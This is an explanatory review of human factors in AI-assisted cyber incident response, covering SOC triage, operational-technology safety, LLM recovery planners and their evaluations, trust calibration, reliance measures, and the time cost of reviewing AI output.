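# Human factors in AI-assisted incident response: trust, review burden and incident command

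## How incidents are handled and where AI takes part

Incident response means detecting attacks on an organisation's computer systems, or failures in them, limiting the damage and restoring service. In most large organisations it starts in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors the systems and investigates alerts. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now summarise evidence and draft reports, and some AI systems also propose or carry out steps to stop an attack. A person, called the operator or, in a SOC, the analyst, usually still has to decide whether to act on the output. Research on human factors in this setting concerns how operators make that decision, how much work it takes to check the AI's output first, and who is accountable for the outcome.

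The same decision comes up in power stations, factories and waterworks, which run on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical processes. Mistakes there have different consequences, and different people must agree on a response.

### One alert, from detection to report

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes events from incidents. An event is anything observable on a computer system, such as a login or a software update. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or that breaks the law or the organisation's security rules. Most events are harmless, and SOC analysts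 spend much of their day finding the few that are not.

In a hypothetical case, an accounts employee at a water company opens an email attachment, which starts a program that contacts an unknown server. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors activity on each computer, detects the program and sends a warning to the security information and event management (SIEM) system. The SIEM collects logs from across the organisation and matches them against rules for suspicious behaviour. It then raises an alert, which is how cases usually begin. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on a survey by the training company SANS of 444 people who work in security monitoring and operations. Of those who answered the question on triggers, 86% named endpoint alerts, 78% automated SIEM alerts and 77% reports from ordinary users.

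The alert opens a ticket, a shared record of the case's evidence, status and owner. A first-tier analyst, often a junior one, begins triage by checking whether the alert is genuine, how serious it is and how urgent it is. The analyst looks up whose laptop it is, whether the attachment matches a known attack, and whether other machines have contacted the same server, then records a conclusion about what the alert means, called a verdict. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes two possible verdicts: "interesting", which sends the case upwards, and "not-interesting", which marks a false positive. Many SOCs use finer categories, but the consequences are much the same. Escalating a false positive wastes a senior colleague's time, while dismissing a real attack closes the ticket, and perhaps nobody looks at it again.

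In this case the analyst finds that the laptop's user has also logged in to a file server at an odd hour, and escalates. In the usual structure, as Habibzadeh and colleagues describe it, second-tier analysts investigate complex or severe cases in depth and start to repair the damage, third-tier analysts handle major incidents and search for attackers that no alert has revealed, and the fourth tier manages the SOC. NIST's terms are slightly different. Nelson and colleagues use "escalation" for adding resources or time to a case and "elevation" for bringing in a higher level of management, and a case can need either without the other.

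Once the second-tier analyst confirms that someone has stolen the employee's password, the SOC declares an incident and begins containment, which means stopping the attack from spreading. Analysts often work from a playbook, a written set of steps for a common type of incident. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software can carry out some of those steps across several systems at once, such as disabling the account and cutting the laptop off from the network. Even this simple case involves a choice because, as Nelson and colleagues point out, quick recovery can conflict with watching the attacker for longer or investigating more thoroughly. An organisation's leadership, rather than an analyst, may decide whether to shut down or rebuild a critical service.

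In the recovery stage that follows, technicians remove what the attacker left behind, rebuild the laptop, reset passwords and restore damaged files from backup. NIST used to assume that this stage would take a day or two, but Nelson and colleagues now expect it to take weeks or months for many incidents. They also advise considering the disruption recovery will cause before deciding when to start. Finally, the analyst writes a report for managers, customers or regulators on what happened and what the team did, and the SOC amends its playbooks where they fell short.

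One such case is manageable, but the number of them creates pressure to bring in AI. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, puts the load at more than 3,000 alerts a day for an enterprise, and nearly half go uninvestigated in many organisations.

### Why a plant is different

Suppose the stolen password also opens a remote connection to the water company's treatment works. Nelson and colleagues' examples of incidents include a similar case, in which an intruder steals credentials from a business network and uses them to make industrial controls shut down or destroy physical equipment.

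In an office, disconnecting a suspect machine from the network usually does little harm. If the verdict was wrong, one employee loses a morning's work. In a plant, the suspect machine may be the one staff use to monitor pressure and chemical dosing, and disconnecting it leaves the process running unmonitored. Stopping the process can also be dangerous. A reactor that loses its cooling may overheat, and a pump that stops abruptly can send a pressure surge down a pipe. Some equipment has to be stopped and restarted in fixed sequences. According to IoT Worlds, a trade blog, responders have to keep the process running or shut it down safely, and keeping data secret is usually a lower priority. A trade blog is weak support for this point, but official guidance reflects the same concern. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) treats OT separately because its performance,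 reliability and safety requirements are distinct.

The decision therefore needs people from more than one profession. A security analyst can tell which machines the attacker has touched, and a plant engineer can tell what will happen to the water if a given controller goes offline. Neither knows enough to approve a recovery plan alone. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance which roles have the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment, and to consult the owners of affected systems when setting priorities. In a large emergency, an incident commander, who has authority over the response's objectives and decisions, has to combine these judgements.

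Many SOCs also monitor little of the plant's equipment. In Crowley's survey, 16% of respondents said their SOC covers all its at-risk connected devices outside ordinary computing, a group that includes industrial controls, building systems and smart sensors, and another 29% reported partial coverage. An AI system that works from the SOC's data will have the same gaps.

False output from AI is correspondingly more serious in a plant. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, lists unsafe operating conditions, equipment damage and production halts among the possible results. However, plant staff can check AI output against the physical process, while an analyst who doubts a summary of log files has mostly more log files to consult.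 CISA recommends training staff to make such checks using other sources, such as a voltage reading, a vibration sensor or their own senses.

### Four degrees of AI involvement

"Using AI" in a response can mean different things, depending on how much the AI does before a person makes a decision. The table shows four degrees of AI involvement, each applied to the laptop in the accounts department.

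| Degree | What the AI system does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises | Condenses several hundred log entries into a paragraph on the laptop's activity | Reads the paragraph and enters a verdict |
| Recommends | Proposes cutting the laptop off from the network, and gives reasons | Decides, then isolates the laptop |
| Acts after approval | Prepares the isolation command and runs it once the operator agrees | Approves, changes or rejects the command |
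| Acts and reports | Isolates the laptop and records the action in the ticket | Reads the record and reverses the action if it was wrong |

When a system only recommends an action, the analyst gets a second look at the target before carrying it out. An analyst who has to isolate the laptop by hand must find it in the management console and will see its name, owner and recent activity on the way. An approval button removes this accidental check, even though a person still makes the decision. With a system that acts and reports, the check comes only after the action, which is tolerable where someone can undo it quickly. Reconnecting a laptop takes minutes, but restarting a treatment works takes longer.

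At every degree of AI involvement, the operator can accept, change or reject the output. Researchers call this behaviour reliance. Trust is the attitude behind it, the operator's expectation that the system will help in an uncertain situation. Reliance and trust can differ, as when a tired analyst approves a command without believing in it. The review burden is the time and mental effort that operators spend checking output before they act on it. A summary creates some burden too, because an analyst has to go back to the logs to be sure that it omits nothing important.

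### What is in use and what vendors claim

AI of some kind is now common in SOCs. Crowley found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, 36% as part of a defined workflow and 43% without one. His question does not specify what staff allow the tools to do, and "machine learning" includes anomaly detectors that are much older than LLMs. In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a survey by a company that sells AI for alert investigation, 40% of respondents have deployed AI in the SOC and 56% are evaluating or piloting it. Differences in the wording of the questions probably explain much of the gap between 79% and 40%.

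Interviews are more informative about the degree of AI involvement. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, and recorded whether they had seen each use of an LLM in practice or only imagined it. LLMs are clearly being used to summarise. Practitioners described using them to condense reports on new threats and make sense of unfamiliar logs, and one SOC moved automatic drafting of incident reports from trial to production during the study.

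AI is used to make some narrower kinds of recommendation. One security chief described a SIEM that turns a plain-language request into a search query, which an analyst can read before relying on the results. Engineers had tried using LLMs to draft detection rules. Thurner and colleagues found experiments and many ideas for the larger task of recommending a verdict on an alert, but no participant reported a triage tool that drew on the organisation's own past alerts.

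It is harder to tell how many SOCs have AI act after an analyst approves, because neither Crowley's percentages nor Prophet Security's measure this. SOAR software could pause a playbook until an analyst approved the next step long before LLMs, and an AI model's actions can require the same approval.

The closest thing Thurner and colleagues found to a system that acts and reports was an LLM application at an international company with more than 150,000 employees. It automated parts of the company's response, such as triage of the "impossible traveller" alert, a single, well-understood type that fires when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. Vendors claim far more. Splunk's *Building a Trusted Autonomous SOC Beyond Human Scale*, a post by a leading SIEM supplier, calls the self-running SOC a dream that is "no longer theoretical". SC Media's *New 2026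 Agentic SecOps Report*, a page promoting a white paper, describes AI that handles 2,000 alerts a day, closing 1,700 and passing 300 to people. The page puts the human workload before AI at 50 decisions a day and calls the increase to 300 a tripling, although it is sixfold. Such figures are best read as illustrations of a sales argument.

Other surveys from 2026 also cast doubt on the idea that autonomous response is routine. The Hacker News (2026), a trade news site, reported on a survey of roughly 200 SOCs in which about 10% of respondents said AI had delivered excellent value and 71% said it had delivered some value or none. In *Why is AI Still Hard to Trust, Measure, and Govern?* (2026), the security-automation vendor Swimlane reports that, in a separate SANS survey, nearly half of adopting organisations never reach mature production use.

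The recommended limits are tighter in OT. CISA typically places LLMs in the business networks above the plant, where they may work on data that staff have exported from it, and simpler predictive models nearer the machinery, for jobs such as spotting equipment faults early. It advises that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", and that owners should limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. A recovery planner is an AI system that proposes an ordered set of actions to contain an incident and restore service. Under CISA's advice, a planner used in a plant would either recommend actions or carry them out after approval, whatever algorithm produced its plan.

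### Kinds of evidence

Theory provides the concept of trust calibration, which is how well an operator's trust matches what an AI system can do in a given situation. It can also predict when checking the system is worth the effort, but these predictions still need testing. In an experiment, researchers decide in advance which AI outputs are wrong, so they can count how often people accept them and test whether a different explanation or display changes the count. However, the participants know that no real company will suffer. Researchers who embed themselves in a SOC see the interruptions and shortcuts that a laboratory leaves out, but usually in only one or two workplaces.

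Usage logs cover far more decisions. They record that an analyst accepted a verdict, but seldom whether the analyst checked it first or whether it was right. Interviews and surveys can capture attitudes that logs miss, but the results depend on what people are willing to report and how others interpret their answers. For example, Swimlane found that 63% of respondents reported shortcomings in AI's ability to detect or respond to threats, and concluded that the remaining 37% trust it. But respondents who reported no shortcomings may not have looked for any.

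Emergency exercises test whether a team can make decisions together under time pressure, but the organisers write the scenario. Laws and guidance establish who is supposed to answer for a decision, who may not be the one who made it. Incident reports describe real emergencies, but organisations write many of them about their own incidents.

Far more of this evidence concerns alert triage than plant recovery. SOC analysts make similar decisions many times a day, so researchers can log them, repeat them and compare analysts. Serious plant incidents are rare and differ from each other, and nobody can responsibly stage one in a working treatment plant, so researchers studying how engineers would judge an AI's recovery plan have to rely largely on simulators, exercises and what engineers tell them.

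## How an AI recovery planner makes a plan

*Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) describes one recovery planner in full, and the planner's code, training data and model are publicly available. The planner is a research prototype for ordinary computer networks and was not tested on plant equipment. Its steps matter to anyone who has to approve its plans, because a plan can read well despite a mistake at an early step.

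### From log files to a recovery state

The planner starts from a written description of the network and a set of logs, such as alerts from intrusion detection software. It extracts host names and the catalogue numbers of known software flaws, then looks them up in an online threat database because the attack may be newer than the model's training data. The prompt also includes a short description of the incident that names the infected machine and the malware.

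The language model behind the planner, DeepSeek-R1-14B, is small enough to run on an organisation's own hardware, so the logs do not have to go to an outside company. Hammar and colleagues trained it further on 68,000 examples, each pairing an incident with a correct next action or a correct assessment of progress. They built 500 of these from attacks on their own test network and chose the answers by hand. Two larger models, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, generated the rest in the same style, so the planner learned what counts as a good response largely from other language models.

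The planner tracks progress with a recovery state, a list of six yes-or-no conditions:

- Contained: the attack can no longer spread.
- Assessed: the team knows its scope and severity.
- Preserved: the forensic evidence is safe.
- Evicted: the attacker has lost access and the malicious code is gone.
- Hardened: the same attack would not work again.
- Restored: services and user access are back.

A response starts at (0,0,0,0,0,0) and ends at (1,1,1,1,1,1), where 1 means a condition is true and 0 means it is not. The language model infers this state from the logs because nobody observes it directly. After each proposed action, the model predicts which conditions have become true.

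### Choosing the next action

Hammar and colleagues treat the response as a stochastic shortest path problem, which resembles planning a route on a map. The places are the 64 possible recovery states, and each action is a road out of the current place that counts as one step. The problem is stochastic because an action may fail or achieve more than expected, so the same road can lead to different places. The aim is to reach (1,1,1,1,1,1) in the fewest steps on average.

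In symbols, let s be the current state, a an action, and J(s) the expected number of actions still needed from s, with J = 0 at full recovery. The expected number of actions if the response continues with a is:

Q(s, a) = 1 + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)

The 1 counts the action itself. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all states s′. The planner picks the candidate action with the smallest Q.

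Nobody knows the true P or J during a live attack, so the language model estimates both. It proposes three candidate actions. For each one, it predicts the next state, proposes another action, and repeats until it predicts that all six conditions hold. The planner simulates three such futures per candidate and averages their lengths. These simulations follow whatever action the model proposes next, whereas an exact solution would also need the best action at every later state. The same model proposes the actions and evaluates them.

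An action counts as hallucinated, in this work, if it leaves the expected remaining time unchanged. Hammar and colleagues prove that the planner avoids such actions if at least one candidate is useful, there are enough simulations, and the following condition holds:

δ > 2η‖J‖(‖J̃‖ + 1)

Here δ is the smallest saving from a useful action, η limits the error in the model's predictions on a scale from 0 to 2, and ‖J‖ and ‖J̃‖ are the longest true and estimated remaining times. The condition is strict, because if both times are 10 actions and a useful action saves one, η must be below 1/220, or about 0.005. In the tests, adding candidates reduced hallucinations more slowly than the theory allows, and the researchers concluded that the model did not fully meet the conditions.

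### A ransomware incident

One of the test incidents involves a server infected with CryptoDefense, ransomware that encrypts files and demands payment. The alerts show the server contacting an outside address through which the attackers control it. The reference plan described here was used in the tests, but the rejected candidates and estimates are made up for illustration.

At the start the state is (0,0,0,0,0,0). Suppose the model proposes three actions:

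| Candidate action | Predicted next state | Further actions | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the server and block the outside address | (1,0,0,0,0,0) | 5 | 6 |
| Patch a program that the server does not run | (0,0,0,0,0,0) | 6 | 7 |
| Wipe the server's hard drive at once | (1,0,0,1,0,0) | 4 | 5 |

The planner correctly rejects the patch, but it chooses the wipe because wiping the drive appears to contain the attack and evict the attacker in a single action. This estimate is wrong because wiping the drive destroys the evidence, so the "preserved" condition can never become true. If the model predicts this loss, the simulated recovery takes much longer and the planner chooses disconnection instead. The choice depends on one prediction about evidence, which may not appear in the finished plan.

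If the planner chooses disconnection, the model marks the attack as contained, although nobody has yet pulled the cable. The second step in the reference plan is to search the network switch's traffic for other machines contacting the same address, which brings the state to (1,1,0,0,0,0). The third is to make a complete copy of the infected drive. The last three steps are to wipe the server, upgrade all the servers from Windows XP and restore the data from backup. The plan takes six actions in total, which is the best possible score for this incident.

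### How the planner performed

Hammar and colleagues tested the planner on logs of 25 incidents from four public datasets, plus five false alarms. The attacks included malware, denial of service and multi-stage intrusions. They compared the planner with DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and o3, which are all far larger than the planner's own model but lack its extra training.

The main measure, "recovery time", counts the actions taken, and an action that includes unnecessary steps counts as two. The planner averaged 13.46, against 16.21 for Gemini 2.5 and 17.28 for o3. This is 17% lower than Gemini 2.5, the best competitor, and the published figure of "up to 22%" matches the gap to o3. Failure rates were similar, at 3.0% for the planner and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5, so most of the gain came from fewer wasted actions. Removing the lookahead step raised the average to 20.87, and removing the extra training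 raised it to 25.68.

These results are only loosely related to hours of downtime, because disconnecting a cable and upgrading every server in the company each count as one action. One dataset also contains exploits that the researchers had run on their own network to create training examples, which may have favoured the planner on that dataset.

The researchers also wrote the correct plans used for marking, because the datasets contain no response plans. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) explain in a follow-up paper, *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, that they wrote these plans by hand from the known details of each attack. They used standard procedures as a guide, but another experienced responder might have chosen a different plan.

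The follow-up also lets the planner abstain. If the predicted remaining times of the three candidates differ too much, it selects no action and requests feedback, which could come from a security expert or from a test on a copy of the system. Predictions of 5, 5 and 6 remaining actions differ enough to trigger a request. With abstention, the hallucination rate fell from 6% to 2%. The planner made 2.24 requests on average, of which 1.13 were unnecessary. The check compares only the predicted times, so three bad actions with the same optimistic prediction would pass.

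No operator took part in the reported tests of either version, and Hammar and colleagues left trials with security operators to future work. They argue that having an operator judge whether each action is hallucinated "defeats the purpose" of using a language model, but they also recommend that in most cases a human validate actions before they are executed.

### Planning in a copy of the network

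*Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) describes a planner that uses a digital twin, a simulated copy of a real system, to separate choosing a strategy from writing commands. A conventional planning algorithm decides which machine to recover first, a language model writes the commands for that machine, and the twin tests them.

The planner first guesses which attack methods were used. The language model reads the logs ten times, and the planner keeps the methods that appear in more than half of the answers. It then tries these methods between connected machines in the twin to estimate how easily the attack could spread along each link. It uses these estimates to simulate different recovery orders and selects the one with the lowest expected penalty. Delaying the recovery of an important machine adds more to the penalty than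 delaying that of a minor one.

For the machine at the front of the queue, the language model proposes several actions and simulates how recovery would continue after each. The twin runs the actions and measures how many seconds they take. The planner rules out any action that fails, carries out the fastest remaining option in the twin, and feeds the result back to the language model. It repeats this until the machine has met all six recovery conditions.

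Gao and colleagues ran three attack scenarios on a twin with five servers, 50 times each. They compared the new planner with four general-purpose models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) and two specialised systems, one of which was the 2025 planner. The new planner recovered the network in about 90% of runs. The general-purpose models recovered it in less than 75%, even though they were given the new planner's recovery order, and the specialised systems recovered it in between 50% and 65%. The new planner's commands also ran 15.1% faster on average than those of the general-purpose models, not counting the time spent on planning, running the language model and testing in the twin.

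In a separate test of 150 incident examples, Codex, an AI coding agent with access to the correct answers, judged that the model's proposed action advanced recovery as far as the correct one in 85% of cases. No security analyst assessed the output in this test either.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the design depends heavily on its first guess about the attack. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (Gao, Chen and Li, 2026) therefore describes a later version that replays the inferred attack in the digital twin. If the replay produces different alerts or affects different machines from the real incident, the language model can revise its account once. The test network had about 33 components.

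| Scenario | Attack steps identified | Recovery rate | Best competitor's recovery rate | Planning time | Execution time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice attacker | 50% | 90% | 72% | 80 min | 44 s |
| Experienced attacker | 76% | 88% | 67% | 103 min | 138 s |
| Expert attacker | 100% | 86% | 60% | 107 min | 144 s |

The recovery rate was highest in the scenario where the model missed half of the attacker's steps, so a plan can evidently pass its tests in the twin even when it is based on a badly incomplete account of the attack. Planning took far longer than execution, although an organisation with more computing power could plan faster.

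Both studies also used the twin as the test environment, so any difference between the twin and a real network could not affect the results. Neither study reports a test with operators. An accurate twin is harder to build for a plant because it has to reproduce the physical process as well as the computers.

### When recovery starts too late

All these planners assume that a route to full recovery still exists. Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, examined whether that holds for industrial processes. Their auditing tool searches for attacks that use up a plant's safety margin before the alarm sounds, so that the plant's recovery procedure fails even when it runs as written.

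In the paper's water treatment example, a tank normally stands at level 80, the alarm sounds at 90 and the tank overflows above 100. The attacker gradually raises the inflow and reduces the drainage. By the time the recovery procedure starts, the level is 96 and rising by 1.5 units a second. The inlet valve takes three seconds to close, by which point the level has reached 100.5 and the tank overflows, even though detection worked and the response was correct.

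The tool generated 517 attack scenarios across three test systems for manufacturing, chemical processing and water treatment. In 392 of them, it was too late to recover. In 222 of these, the procedure could not restore the process in time. In the other 170, the recovery caused a new hazard. For example, venting gas from an overheating reactor can overload the equipment that neutralises it and release toxic gas. Earlier alarms and other general safety improvements cut the 392 to 111.

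The tool deliberately looks for cases that end in failure, so the 76% failure rate does not estimate how often real attacks end this way. Two existing attack generators produced such cases in only 7% and 8% of their scenarios. Still, the median time left at detection was between 5 and 18 seconds, depending on the test system. That is too short for a person to approve a plan, let alone for a planner to spend 80 minutes computing one. Automatic controls and procedures prepared in advance have to cover those first seconds, and a planner could be useful only for the longer recovery that follows.

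An automated agent carried out the recovery procedures in these tests. Abbas and colleagues say they do not model human improvisation, adaptation from experience or joint decision-making, though they argue that valve speeds and safety interlocks would also limit a human operator. Using an agent instead of people could bias the results in either direction. An experienced crew might save a process that the written procedure cannot, but people may also need several seconds to read an alarm before they act.

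Plant staff contributed to one part of the work, in which the researchers applied the tool to records from the steam boiler of a commercial fertiliser plant and found an attack that would force an emergency shutdown. The plant's engineers confirmed that the finding was relevant, and the plant changed its recovery guidance to include earlier intervention. But the engineers were reviewing an audit, which is a different task from working with recommendations during an emergency, as operators do in control-room experiments.

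### What a reviewer has to check

In the version with abstention, Hammar and colleagues instruct the language model to return, for each step, an action and an explanation of why it is necessary. The output omits the rejected candidates and the predicted recovery times, so a reviewer has to reconstruct some of the reasoning, which may or may not be worth the time.

The reviewer needs to check the inferred state first, because every later choice depends on it. This means confirming which machines the attacker reached and whether each condition marked as complete is true. In one of the five-server tests by Gao and colleagues, the attacker mainly compromised three servers, and the model estimated only a 58% chance that each of the other two was safe. An operator who accepted a similar assessment might take healthy servers out of service.

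Each action then needs its own check that the machine, account or software flaw it names exists and that the action achieves what the explanation claims. A digital twin helps most at this step because it catches commands that do not run.

The order of steps matters on each machine, such as copying the drive before wiping it, and so does the order in which machines are recovered. The 33-component planner weights every compromised component equally when it calculates the penalty for delay, so a payroll database counts the same as a test server. Someone who knows the organisation has to correct the order of the machines.

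The planners minimise the number of actions or the time to recover, and their calculations largely leave out side effects. Hammar and colleagues tell the model to avoid unnecessary disruption, but their formula for choosing between actions has no separate term for it. In a plant, the engineers have to check for side effects.

Finally, the reviewer has to ask whether each action can be undone. Gao and colleagues restore the twin to a saved checkpoint after testing each set of candidates, so a bad action does no lasting damage there. A real network has a checkpoint only if somebody has made one. Responders can quickly unblock an address, but they can't recover the contents of a wiped drive without a copy. Before the reviewer approves the wipe in the ransomware plan, someone has to check that the forensic copy opens and the backup restores.

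## Theory: when trust fits the system and when checking pays

One operator tests the backup, then approves a plan to wipe a server. Another approves the same plan because the planner has been right all month, and a third because six more requests are waiting. The ticket shows the same approval in all three cases. Theories of trust in automation explain why the reasons matter, and simple arithmetic shows when a check is worth the effort. Much of the theory predates language models and comes from work on aircraft, ships and process plants, so applying it to incident response takes some inference.

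### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. What people observe or hear about a system forms their beliefs, which shape their trust. Trust leads to an intention to use the system, and people act on that intention if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and confidence in their own ability also affect whether they rely on the system. An analyst who trusts the planner may still write a short plan by hand because loading the logs would take longer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust a little differently, as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, but also distinguishes trust from acting on advice.

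This distinction limits what questionnaires can show. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. A trusting disposition is also a poor predictor of careless reliance. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of automation failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers.

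Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. An operator whose trust is right on average can still trust the system too much on some tasks and too little on others. Suppose a planner chooses the right action in 95% of laptop infections and 45% of incidents involving plant controllers, and handles equal numbers of each. An analyst who expects it to be right 70% of the time in both is correct on average, but will check the laptop plans too much and the controller plans far too little. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

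They also ask how specific trust is. With high functional specificity, an operator trusts some functions of a system more than others. A plant engineer might accept the planner's commands for rebuilding a server but not its choice of which server to rebuild first. With high temporal specificity, an operator's trust adjusts to changes from moment to moment. If the log feed from one site fails at noon, the planner's information about that site is immediately out of date, and an operator who still trusts it as much as in the morning is trusting it too much.

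Operators need information to adjust their trust in this way, and Lee and See group it into performance (what the system has achieved so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it to do). A SOC that triages thousands of alerts can build a performance record within weeks. A plant may not see enough serious incidents in a decade to build one, so its engineers have to judge a recovery planner mostly by its process and purpose. Hammar and colleagues trained their planner on incidents in ordinary computer networks, which gives a plant engineer little reason to trust it with a chemical reactor. Lee and See note that trust based on only one of the three tends to be volatile, so an engineer who knows a planner only from a good demonstration may abandon it after one bad plan.

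Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define misuse as over-reliance on automation, and disuse as neglecting or underusing it. In this field, over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

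Disuse often begins with false alarms, according to Parasuraman and Riley, because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose 10 of a day's 100,000 events belong to real attacks, and a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of harmless events. It will raise 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Analysts who stop taking its alerts seriously are responding sensibly to its record, but they will miss some of the 9 true alerts.

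Parasuraman and Riley also call it abuse when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the effect on the people who still work in it. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. When an analyst approves a bad plan, part of the cause may be a manager who decided months earlier how many approvals one person could handle.

### Measuring reliance case by case

The obvious way to measure reliance is to count how often people accept correct output and reject incorrect output. This overstates the value of the AI's advice, because people would often have reached the same answer without it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to decide first, show them the AI's advice, and let them decide again. They propose two measures:

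- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong switches to correct advice.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which a person who was right keeps to that answer against wrong advice.

In the invented example below, an analyst labels each of 100 alerts "interesting" or "not-interesting", sees the AI's verdict on each, and then gives a final verdict. Because there are only two possible verdicts, the analyst and the AI agree whenever both are right or both are wrong.

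| Analyst's first verdict | AI's verdict | Alerts | Correct final verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65 | 65 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |

RAIR is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%, and RSR is 7 ÷ 10, or 70%. Neither measure uses the first or last row, where the AI confirmed what the analyst already thought. The cruder measure includes those rows. By that measure, the analyst accepted correct advice in 77 of 85 cases, or 91%, although the advice changed nothing in 65 of those cases.

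The analyst ends with 84 correct verdicts, compared with 75 alone. The AI was right 85 times, so an analyst who accepted all its verdicts would have done slightly better, with a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI do better together than either does alone, which is called complementary performance. Two more justified switches would have achieved it here.

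Accuracy weights all errors equally, which is hard to defend in incident response. Wrongly rejecting a good recovery action may delay the work by an hour, while accepting a bad one may destroy the only copy of the evidence. An operator with a low RAIR and a very high RSR could therefore be the right person to approve a disk wipe. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* makes the related criticism that researchers often conflate how people rely on AI with how good their decisions are.

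Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, question whether reliance should be judged by outcomes. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should follow the AI, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Under what they call strategy-graded reliance, accepting advice is appropriate when the AI can be expected to do better than the person, given what is known at the time. By that standard, the analyst in the example would need a reason for each of the 15 rejections, such as knowing that the AI often misreads a certain type of log.

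Outcome measures suit recovery decisions especially badly. Once a team has carried out one plan, nobody can observe what another would have done, so there may be no agreed answer to mark the decision against. Operators also rarely write their own plan before they see the AI's, so there is usually no first decision to compare with the final one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, places RAIR and RSR in one of three main approaches and finds little research, even outside security, on whether the approaches are valid across fields.

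### When checking pays

Reliance measures leave out the time that a person spends on each decision. The following model, which is an illustration with invented numbers, adds it. AI help saves time only if:

waiting + checking + (share rejected × time to redo) < manual time

Suppose an analyst needs 15 minutes to write an incident summary by hand. The AI produces a draft in 2 minutes, the analyst rejects 10% of drafts, and redoing a rejected one takes 15 minutes. If checking takes 5 minutes, the average total is 2 + 5 + (0.1 × 15) = 8.5 minutes, so the AI saves 6.5 minutes. If checking takes 12 minutes, the total is 15.5 minutes, which is longer than writing the summary by hand. The AI saves time only when checking takes less than 11.5 minutes.

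A more accurate AI saves little time if the analyst still has to check its work. Even if it never made a mistake, an analyst who needed 12 minutes to confirm that would spend 14 minutes in total and save only one. Making the draft easier to check would save far more. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial control rooms, describes an early example, an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer aid because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

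Time in the model can mean either staff time or elapsed time, and the choice may change the result. An analyst can work on something else while the AI prepares a draft, so waiting takes little staff time. In a recovery, however, the service stays down while everyone waits. The planner that Gao, Chen and Li tested took well over an hour to plan. If an experienced team could write a plan in an hour, using the planner would prolong the outage however much checking improved.

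The model also assumes that the check catches every mistake. In practice, some wrong output gets through, and a longer check is worth making if it prevents enough damage. The most time worth spending on a check is roughly:

chance that the output is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × cost of the error

Suppose 1% of proposed actions are wrong and a careful check catches 80% of those. If a laptop is wrongly isolated, one employee loses four hours, so the check is worth up to 0.01 × 0.8 × 240 minutes, or about 2 minutes. A wrongly wiped server takes three working weeks to reconstruct, or 7,200 minutes, so the check is worth nearly an hour. An organisation that sets the same review time for every approval will therefore spend too long checking laptop isolations or too little time checking server wipes.

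This calculation doesn't work when an error can injure someone or destroy something irreplaceable. A toxic release can't sensibly be measured in minutes, and the error rate of a new planner in a plant is unknown. It makes more sense to require certain checks for every irreversible action, however reliable the planner seems, or to make the action reversible. Making a tested copy of the drive before wiping it reduces the time lost to a mistake from three weeks to a few hours.

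### When approvals form a queue

A check worth doing on one case may still be impossible to do on every case. If a SOC's AI requests 40 approvals an hour and each takes 4 minutes, three reviewers are busy for 160 of their combined 180 minutes, or 89% of the time. At 50 requests an hour, the work takes 200 minutes, so the backlog grows by 5 requests an hour and reaches 40 by the end of an eight-hour shift.

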